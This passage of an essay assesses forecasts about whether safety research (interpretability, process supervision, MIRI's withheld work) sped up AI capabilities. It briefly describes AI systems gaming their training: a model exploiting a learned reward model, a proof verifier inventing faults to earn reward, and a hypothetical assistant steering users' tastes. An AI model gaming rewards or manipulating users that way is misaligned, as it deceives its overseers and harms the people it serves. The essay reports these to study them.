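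H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. To see whether it would also do better on real text, which mattered more, Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better.

| Layer type | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Older gated state space layer | 24.0 | 19.8 |
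| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. In the first column, a layer designed around two toy tasks closed most of the gap to the transformer. The second column, for hybrids that kept just two attention layers, matters more for the side effect because companies later adopted hybrids. There, the older design did almost as well as H3, presumably because attention supplied the recall it lacked. In these results, the change that interpretability inspired improved the score by 3 points in a model without attention and by 0.2 points in a hybrid.

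Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest predicted text better than GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, and a 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. They also wrote a faster convolution algorithm, which drew on no interpretability research and which they considered critical for training models this large.

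### Hyena, and what the designers said they owed

Two months later, many of the same researchers extended the method in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They made the recall task harder by using longer texts and more possible tokens, and added other tasks such as counting and arithmetic. Their layer, Hyena, replaced H3's state space layers with long convolutions whose weights come from a small neural network. On texts of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got associative recall right 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for H3.

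On ordinary text, Hyena matched a transformer of about 350 million parameters with 20% less training compute. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000. The results were promising for a small model, though attention was still faster on shorter texts.

Both groups credited interpretability. Fu and colleagues described their tasks as "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning" and cited Olsson's paper. In a post announcing Hyena, Poli and colleagues said the work "would not have been possible without" several things, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". They named Olsson's paper and two others. (The formal acknowledgements in the H3 and Hyena papers thank colleagues and funders and don't mention interpretability.)

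The second statement became the standard evidence that interpretability has side effects. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post from 2023, quotes it but leaves out the middle of the sentence, where Poli and colleagues first credit earlier work on long-sequence models and convolutions. In the full sentence, they credit interpretability as one of several influences.

The counterfactual effect is smaller still, because the associative recall test didn't come from Olsson's paper. Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others about networks with a fast-changing memory. A designer who had never heard of induction heads could have used the same test. The interpretability work gave a reason to think this test mattered, and H3 followed about nine months later.

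### The forecast that this kind of architecture would lose

In one of the clearer forecasts of the time, the case study predicted that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer and that "this type of architecture" was unlikely to become the state of the art. Its author had considered the worry about interpretability mostly theoretical until H3 provided a real example.

This was right for H3 and Hyena themselves, and the evidence came quickly. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compared models on common language tests. The 2.7-billion-parameter H3 hybrid averaged 58.0%, ahead of GPT-Neo's 56.5% but behind the 59.1% of Pythia, a newer transformer of nearly the same size. The paper's own model, also called Mamba, scored 63.3%. Gu and Dao also found H3 and Hyena about equally good at the induction head task, contrary to the Hyena paper's result. Together AI combined Hyena with transformer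 components in StripedHyena, but the design didn't spread widely among language models.

"This type of architecture" could also mean any model that replaces most of its attention with layers with a fixed-size memory. On that reading, the forecast has been much less accurate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from September 2025, has three layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet for every attention layer. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the following month, uses the same ratio with its own variant. Alibaba has kept developing the approach. *FlashQLA* (2026), a paper about running Gated DeltaNet on long inputs, cites the Qwen team's April 2026 code for it and an August report on the design of Qwen3.8-Next.

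Researchers outside those companies have come to similar conclusions. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* quotes the developers of Olmo Hybrid, who found that hybrids beat transformers on benchmarks and on long texts, and who expected hybrids to be more widely adopted. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which used a hybrid for MiniMax-01, went back to full attention for M2 later in 2025.

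Some prominent open-weight models are hybrids and others aren't. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the state of the art is a hybrid. The forecast was correct about the two papers it covered but looks doubtful for the wider family. It had no date or definition, so it would be unfair to call it wrong.

### Whether today's hybrids descend from induction heads

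If hybrids did win, interpretability would deserve blame (or credit) only to the extent that it led to them. Some of its influence is easy to trace. Gu and Dao started from the H3 block and combined it with another standard component. They also named the induction head task as one of two toy tasks that guided their main idea, selectivity.

Selectivity means letting $B$, $C$ and the size of each memory update depend on the current token. A layer can then store a relevant token and ignore an irrelevant one, which fixed weights don't allow. A selective layer can't use the convolution shortcut, so Gu and Dao wrote a different algorithm that uses a chip's fast memory efficiently. On a task that requires copying scattered tokens and skipping the rest, putting a selective layer inside the H3 block raised its score from 57.0% to 99.7%. After training on induction head sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba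 solved sequences of a million tokens perfectly, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

A survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), treats H3 as the best of the designs that kept fixed weights, and as the end of that approach. Mamba kept H3's test and much of its structure but dropped the fixed weights that had defined H3's layers.

Gated DeltaNet has a second and older line of ancestors, which begins with linear attention. This stores associations in a matrix $S$. To file a value $v$ under a key $k$, the layer adds their product to the matrix, and to look something up it multiplies the matrix by a query $q$:

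$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

If all keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, querying with a key returns exactly the value filed under it. But a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular keys. Beyond that number, new entries interfere with old ones.

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes a remedy, DeltaNet, which looks up what the memory currently returns for a key and corrects the error:

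$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

With $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. The rule comes from Widrow and Hoff (1960), and other researchers had applied it to linear attention by 2021. The 2024 paper made it fast enough to train at scale. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) then added a factor, taken from Mamba's successor Mamba2, that fades the whole memory when the text changes subject.

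| Part of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Origin | Debt to induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of keys and values | Linear attention and older fast-weight networks | None, since it came first |
| Correcting the old value | A learning rule from 1960 | None, since it came first |
| Fading the memory | Mamba2, and recurrent networks from around 2000 | Partial, through Mamba |
| Short convolution over recent tokens | A standard component that H3 used as its shift layer | Partial, through H3 |
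| A few attention layers | Several hybrids, including H3 | Slight |

The last row is "slight" because the idea of mixing in attention predates H3. One of the DeltaNet hybrids takes its placement of two attention layers from H3, but the main mechanism comes from the older line of work and would exist even if nobody had discovered induction heads.

Interpretability probably had more influence through the tests. Designers of these layers now routinely test associative recall, which is still the layers' weak point. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and measured how well they retrieved facts from a passage. Gated DeltaNet alone averaged 30.6% and a transformer 37.0%, while two hybrids with some attention scored 39.0% and 40.1%. Fu and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2022, and it helps explain why hybrids keep some attention layers. No one knows how many months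 the tests saved. Designers would have noticed poor recall eventually, because users would have complained that models forgot what was in their documents.

### "Almost no side effects so far"

One participant in the 2023 debate said interpretability's capability side effects to date were practically zero, and asked for a single example of a state-of-the-art advance it had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena, a fair example of influence but not state of the art. A comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, counted two examples in total, both language-model papers from the same lab within a few months.

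A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* wrote that machine learning researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that as far as they knew, none of these had contributed to a leading model or persisted with scaling. The commenter attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built structure. Asked for exceptions other than attention, the obvious one, the commenter listed skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalisation.

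This was about right as a description of the record in 2023, but the forecast that such gains would keep failing to survive scaling now needs qualifying. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest H3 model, and its layers include ideas that passed through H3 and Mamba. Some of that work therefore survived scaling, but interpretability contributed little to it, and "decisively influenced" is still too strong.

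The exceptions are also a reason for caution about the argument. Most attempts to build structure into networks fail, but the few that worked are in practically every model. The commenter also recognized that because so few advances stick, each new case provides little evidence, though a single one that did stick could matter a great deal. A forecaster who always predicts "no effect" will usually be right but will miss the rare paper that has a large effect.

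The commenter on Soares's post who counted only two papers also gave a reason to expect more side effects in future: most progress had come from people tinkering with designs and keeping what worked, but tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers might turn to interpretability for ideas. Habryka was among those who had raised this possibility. Hyena fits the argument rather well, because Poli and colleagues said they made their breakthrough by scaling the problem down. Their toy tasks, which drew on an explanation of what attention does, took at most a few minutes on common hardware. Performance on them mirrored results at larger scales, so they could replace some of the tinkering.

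### Nanda's forecast about grokking

In the spring of 2023, Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, made a forecast about his own research on grokking. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts getting new ones right. Nanda had taken apart a network trained to add numbers and keep the remainder, and found that it used trigonometry. He said he would be pretty surprised if this turned out to be directly useful for capabilities. If it did help, he expected it to do so indirectly, for instance through a better general science of deep learning or through more people taking up the subject.

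The opposing forecast was that understanding grokking might explain why networks sometimes generalise fast, and that others could then change how they train models to make them learn faster. The person who suggested this still considered the work clearly good on balance.

Awkwardly for Nanda, the Hyena announcement had come out on 7 March 2023, and it acknowledged three pieces of interpretability work, including his research and the paper that first described grokking. Poli and colleagues didn't say what they had taken from either, but one of their toy tasks was addition, the kind of problem used in grokking research.

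This case shows why it helps to separate whether a side effect occurs from how it occurs. Nanda predicted no direct benefit and named inspiration as the likelier path. A line of thanks in a blog post is very indirect influence, so it fits that prediction, though a strict judge could say that a side effect already existed when he made it. There is no public sign that anyone trains large models faster because of his analysis. His forecast has held up for more than three years, and the more worrying one hasn't come true so far.

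### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The strongest fears were about a problem interpretability hadn't yet solved. Researchers would like each neuron in a network to represent one thing, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

A network with only two dimensions can represent three features by giving each one an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first feature is active, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes this error. If two features are active at once, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well as long as few features are active together. A network with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly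 more directions that are nearly perpendicular, which makes it very hard for a person to tell which ones represent features.

Sparse autoencoders try to find those directions. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's internal activity $x$ as a combination of directions $D$ from a long list. It chooses the strengths $f$ and the directions to keep this quantity small:

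$$\lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

One commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expected a solution to superposition to have large safety benefits in the short term but do more harm than good overall. More people work on capabilities, the commenter reasoned, and capabilities are easier to improve, so general knowledge about networks will mostly help capabilities. The same commenter claimed that every paper using interpretability for capabilities seemed to rely on Anthropic's exploratory work on transformers, and recommended studying models' values instead. Nanda thought superposition was among the biggest open problems in the field and that solving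 it was well worth any side effects. A third view was that the effect depended on the form of the solution, and that a sparse coding scheme would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that let people decode features everywhere in the network.

The third forecast is the easiest to check because sparse autoencoders are a sparse coding scheme. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, which fits one direction in the model's activity to labelled examples, worked better. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

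The third forecast has been right so far, since sparse autoencoders have brought no capability gain comparable even to H3. The first belongs under "not yet" in the grid of forecasts and outcomes, because it was about what would happen if somebody solved superposition, and sparse autoencoders, which lose to a simple probe, haven't solved it. People could easily misremember this forecast in a few years as a false alarm.

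Researchers have also begun to use probes in training. In early 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes on a model's internal activity as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, to make the model state fewer falsehoods. Nanda had singled out interpretability-assisted RLHF in 2023 as work that could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. Whether the result counts as a capability side effect depends on the distinction that Hendrycks and Mazeika drew for truthfulness. The model has become more capable if it gets more answers right, and better calibrated if it withdraws claims because it is unsure, though customers will pay for either improvement.

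### Whether interpretability was just too weak to have side effects

The reassuring forecasts all relied on a limited track record. Critics argued that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it could not yet do much at all, and that it would help both safety and capabilities once it improved. Soares thought in 2023 that the field wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but that if it ever succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability gains first. Another participant thought real safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Since people had found existing architectures largely by guesswork, anyone with that much understanding would probably see how to improve them.

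The argument is plausible, and the sparse autoencoder results support part of it. The method that produced no side effect also did poorly at the safety task, so it is very weak evidence about whether a method that works would have side effects.

The argument fits almost any record, since side effects would show that interpretability is dangerous and their absence would show only that it is immature. One commenter on the case study pointed out that anyone who is pessimistic about what interpretability can do for safety should be equally pessimistic about what it can do for capabilities. Another doubted that capabilities will benefit more just because they are easier to improve. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add hardly anything, whereas the first workable approach to a hard safety problem could be hugely valuable. H3's small counterfactual effect is what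 one would expect if this objection is right.

Comparing findings within interpretability can test the argument without waiting for the whole field to mature. If better understanding brings larger side effects, the best-understood mechanisms should have had the largest. Induction heads fit this, since researchers could explain them step by step and a new architecture followed within a year. Grokking fits badly, since Nanda's account of the adding network was about as complete as explanations in this field get, but it led only to a thank-you. The obvious difference is that induction heads occur in real language models and do something that a competing design also has to do.

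That suggests a team with an interpretability result would do better to ask whether the result identifies an ability that someone could turn into a quick test for new architectures. The induction heads result did, and a careful reader could have seen that in March 2022. But the forecasts discussed here were all made after H3 was published, when the route was already known.

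## Rewarding reasoning steps: a capability gain announced at publication

In May 2023 OpenAI presented process supervision, a way of training models to reason, as both a safety advance and a better way to solve maths problems. The announcement's title stated the capability improvement, so nobody had to guess whether there would be one, as forecasters had to with interpretability. Within two years AI models had become far better at reasoning, but the best-documented of the new models relied on something close to the method that process supervision was supposed to outperform.

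### Grading the answer or grading the steps

A language model usually writes out its working when it solves a maths problem. Outcome supervision bases the training signal only on whether the final answer is right, whereas in process supervision somebody judges each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example of their model reaching the right answer through a false step. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12.

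| Line of the solution | Label from grading the answer | Label from grading the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | Correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

The answer is correct, so outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the nonsensical reasoning about days. The last label on the right is "incorrect" because Uesato and colleagues counted everything after the first major mistake as wrong.

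### Why safety researchers cared

A system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways its trainers would never have approved. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' reported satisfaction. It might steer them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rewarded each action according to whether it looked sensible in itself, the assistant could still influence what its users want, but it would earn no extra reward for doing so.

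Process supervision also favours reasoning that people can follow, which should make a model easier to check, but it requires people to understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a computer can optimise a chip's layout against measures such as power consumption, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. They thought process-based methods would be competitive in general only if human understanding improved, perhaps with help from AI. As a rule of thumb, they recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for everything else.

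### The first comparison

Uesato's team at DeepMind tested both kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They counted how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one bad step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model, the kind of learned scorer that RLHF uses, picked one.

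| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Wrong answers | Bad steps despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
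| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows compare the purest form of outcome supervision with a simple form of process supervision. The models got about the same number of answers right, but the one that learned only from answers made many more mistakes on the way. In the last two rows only the reward model differs, and the results are nearly tied. (The step-trained reward model had human labels for just 1,560 solutions, and the estimates of bad steps are noisy.)

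The reward model trained on final answers agreed with human judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, which helps explain the near tie. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

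A forecaster with only these results would have said that process supervision makes reasoning sounder and barely affects accuracy.

### A negative alignment tax

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear gain in accuracy. The OpenAI team used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, and the largest models started from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team released the labels as the PRM800K dataset.

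Labelling was expensive, so the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The model had missed at least one mistake in each of these. A smaller experiment suggested that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

The process reward model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score a solution of $n$ steps:

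$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

A single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. Ten steps, each rated 95% likely to be correct, give a score of 0.60. If one of those ratings drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.13.

Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out from training, then checked the solution that each reward model ranked highest. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, in the same order.

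The two reward models had learned from different solutions, though, so the kind of supervision wasn't the only difference. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process model's consisted mainly of deliberately chosen hard cases. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and gave every small reward model the same solutions. Process supervision won at every amount of data. They thought Uesato's team had seen a tie because it used too few step labels. (They also described Uesato's result as showing that process supervision needs less data. Uesato and colleagues had reported that outcome supervision needs less labelling.)

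An alignment tax is the loss of performance from using a safer method, such as the drop in InstructGPT's benchmark scores. Developers under pressure to release the most capable model may refuse to accept that loss. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", since the safer method also performed better, and hoped this would encourage people to adopt it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made the same argument, with the caveat that the result might hold only in maths.

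The authors were admirably open about the capability gain. The safety gain was less well supported. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, one participant objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and touched on safety only by analogy. That seems fair. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot, Lightman's team measured movement along the capability axis and argued for movement along the other. By December, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) was counting process supervision among the cheap ways to make an existing model more capable, with a gain of about 8%. (78.2 is 8% more than 72.4.)

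The gain may not have been a side effect. Lightman worked on an OpenAI team called MathGen, and in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* he describes its early aim as making models better at mathematical reasoning. But Jan Leike, who had worked on RLHF from the beginning, was a co-author, and the paper has a section on alignment. The work had two purposes, and the paper already reported measured success at one of them, mathematical reasoning, so predicting that it would help capabilities was about as easy as a forecast can get.

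### Reasoning models that learned from answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the US in a qualifier for the country's Mathematical Olympiad, and credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI has disclosed little about what that training rewarded, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the reward came from grading the reasoning steps.

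Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much more detailed recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. A simple program checked maths answers, and test cases checked code. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

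For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. The training method compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes a solution more probable if its $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all 16 are correctly formatted, each right solution gets an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

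A reward for the final answer doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues had believed that process supervision worked so well because it provided that information. DeepSeek made up for the lack of it by training R1-Zero on many attempts. Training ran for 10,400 rounds of 512 solutions, or about 5.3 million graded attempts, and no person had to read any of them. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded those habits directly.

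The finished model, R1, scored 97.3% on MATH-500, which is normally the same set of 500 problems that Lightman's team held out. Lightman's team scored 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts, which R1 didn't need to do. R1 started from a newer model than GPT-4, so the gap doesn't show which reward is better, but the rise on AIME came from the training alone.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models too, and listed them under "Unsuccessful Attempts". The team gave three reasons:

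- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power.

The team added that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work, and it agreed that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues had tested only ranking. They deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that writes the solutions, which they called a natural next step. The two results are therefore compatible, because a reward model used for ranking only has to be right about a fixed set of solutions, while one used for training has to keep judging new solutions that are shaped by its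 weaknesses.

Uesato and colleagues had warned that optimising for outcomes can produce reasoning that people struggle to follow, and R1-Zero had this problem. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly worse. The alignment tax in this case was positive but small enough for DeepSeek to accept.

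### Grading the reasoning behind a proof

Checking final answers doesn't help when a problem has no short answer, as with a proof, where the problem asks for the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that rewarding final answers had taken models to near-perfect scores on some competitions within a year, but that the models still wrote invalid proofs and often judged bad proofs to be valid. They note that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had made much the same point about safety in 2022, but DeepSeek raised it, ten months after R1, because the flaw limited what its models could do.

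Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier model learned to predict these scores and list each proof's faults. At first it could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. This was the face-mask problem again, now in the grader. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. The proof-writing model then learned from the verifier's scores, and about a quarter of its reward depended on assessing its own proof accurately.

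The resulting system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computing power to search for and check its proofs, and human experts marked the results.

This partly returns to process supervision. The verifier judges the reasoning, but it gives one score to the whole proof, so DeepSeek did not have to define a step. *QED-Nano* (2026) does something similar with a small model, using another model to grade whole proofs against a marking scheme. OpenAI's team also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that OpenAI used some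 kind of learned grader.

Step-level grading has come back mainly in research papers, usually combined with a check on the answer. In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relied on outcome rewards, which give no credit for the correct early steps of a failed solution. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that step scores used alone may reward fluent but wrong solutions. The scores worked best for comparing solutions already sorted by whether the answer was right. *VeriGate* (2026) takes it as given that step-level feedback is useful and addresses how to add it without losing the reliability of checkable answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines scarce step labels with plentiful outcome labels, and reports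 gains both in choosing among solutions and in reinforcement learning.

So DeepSeek's January 2025 verdict now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. But none of this work suggests that step labels could have replaced checkable answers in producing the first reasoning models.

### Right about the gain, probably wrong about the route

The 2023 announcement was correct about capabilities at the time because it reported a measurement, but it was a much poorer guide to what would happen next. A reader who took it at face value would have expected companies to teach reasoning by paying people to label ever more steps. A cautious team might have withheld PRM800K to slow this down. Judging by DeepSeek's recipe, withholding it would probably have done little to delay R1, which used no human labels for individual steps.

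The argument about the alignment tax also implies that developers could abandon process supervision. If they adopt whichever method makes the most capable model, they'll use process supervision only until something cheaper does better. Lightman and colleagues said only that it "could" be adopted more widely, so they weren't exactly wrong, but their reason for expecting this depended on process supervision doing better in one kind of test.

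Some clues were available in mid-2023. Maths competitions have a reliable measure of success, so Uesato's rule of thumb already favoured outcome feedback. Lightman's paper stated that it hadn't tried reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions, and it cited a 2022 study of what goes wrong when training pushes too hard against a learned reward model. Someone who combined these clues might have guessed that rewarding checkable answers would work better at scale. But knowing the outcome can make that guess seem more obvious than it was, as it did for Fischhoff's students.

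All this assumes R1 is typical. If o1 learned from graded reasoning steps, the authors were also right about how the capability gain would come about, at least at OpenAI.

### Whether the work helped anyway

Process supervision could have sped up the development of reasoning models by drawing people and data to the problem, even if it wasn't the method that trained them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that built step-label datasets automatically, without paying for human labels. The usual technique is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) belongs to the same line of work. PRM800K was still in use in October 2026, when *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a proof checker on it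 to compare with its own checker.

With the automatic labels, process supervision still improves capabilities, but much of the safety argument for it no longer applies. A step counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse it. Later researchers who wanted better maths scores had no reason to keep the human judgment, which was the expensive part.

There is a stronger case that the research contributed to capabilities through the people who did it. TechCrunch reported that MathGen is considered instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models, and Lightman appears in an interview that the investment firm Sequoia Capital held with members of the o1 team. Alex Wei, who joined MathGen later, told Scientific American in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that he worked on the Olympiad model. The people who studied step-by-step grading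 went on to build these models, and they presumably learned something from that research. But they might have worked on mathematical reasoning even if no one had thought process supervision was good for safety. Noam Brown, another o1 researcher, told Sequoia Capital that the model followed years of research, much of which hadn't worked out.

Other companies might also have developed reasoning models without OpenAI. DeepSeek applied its answer-based training to a small maths model released before o1, to rule out leaked data from a reasoning model, and the result clearly beat GPT-4o. The ingredients were therefore available by August 2024, though that doesn't show when somebody would have combined them. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says that reasoning took OpenAI years to develop and then spread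 to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. If he is right that it spread from OpenAI, any time the 2023 work saved on o1 probably also led to earlier releases of rival models, including DeepSeek's R1, whose developers had tried process rewards and abandoned them.

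## MIRI's unpublished research: a feared side effect that never appeared

OpenAI announced process supervision and its capability gain together. Five years earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had stopped publishing most of its research, partly because its leaders thought nobody could tell which results would help capabilities. No side effect of the withheld research has come to light. This is weak evidence that the fear was mistaken, because the research also failed and hardly anyone outside MIRI has seen it.

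### An alternative to gradient descent

Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. This can succeed even if nobody understands how the finished network works. MIRI's researchers thought that made gradient descent a poor basis for a system smarter than people, because the system could end up with goals its trainers didn't intend. They pointed to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control to avoid having children.

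In 2017 MIRI started looking for a replacement. *2018 Update* (2018), by MIRI leader Nate Soares with contributions from other staff, described the aim as "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. The researchers also hoped to make parts of an AI's thinking understandable as thinking, and to run experiments on harder alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI kept the technical details private.

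Soares said the team wasn't trying to beat machine learning on efficiency or speed of development, and that its algorithms wouldn't be classifying images anytime soon. But he wanted the new foundations to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent. If a second general-purpose way of building AI ever became competitive, it would be a capability almost by definition. A side effect was therefore very unlikely at first but quite likely later if the project fully succeeded.

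### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

Soares used two comparisons to explain what success might do for capabilities.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The bounds guarantee that rounding errors are no larger than the user assumed, but they don't make the calculation faster. If insights about alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, because they make AI safer without helping anyone build powerful AI sooner.

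Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. If insights about alignment are like this, publishing them could start lines of capability research that nobody had in mind.

Soares found both outcomes plausible and gave no odds. He thought the probability-theory outcome mattered less if human-level AI was close, since a new theory would come too late to influence capabilities much. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, so he didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was close.

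He concluded that it is "very hard to know what ideas may follow five or ten years after" an insight. MIRI therefore treated its results as hazardous until shown harmless and kept them internal by default. It released a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

This is mostly a prediction that forecasts will fail, so it doesn't fit the categories of hit and miss. The checkable part is a conditional claim that if MIRI substantially succeeded in understanding alignment, the same concepts might well improve capabilities too.

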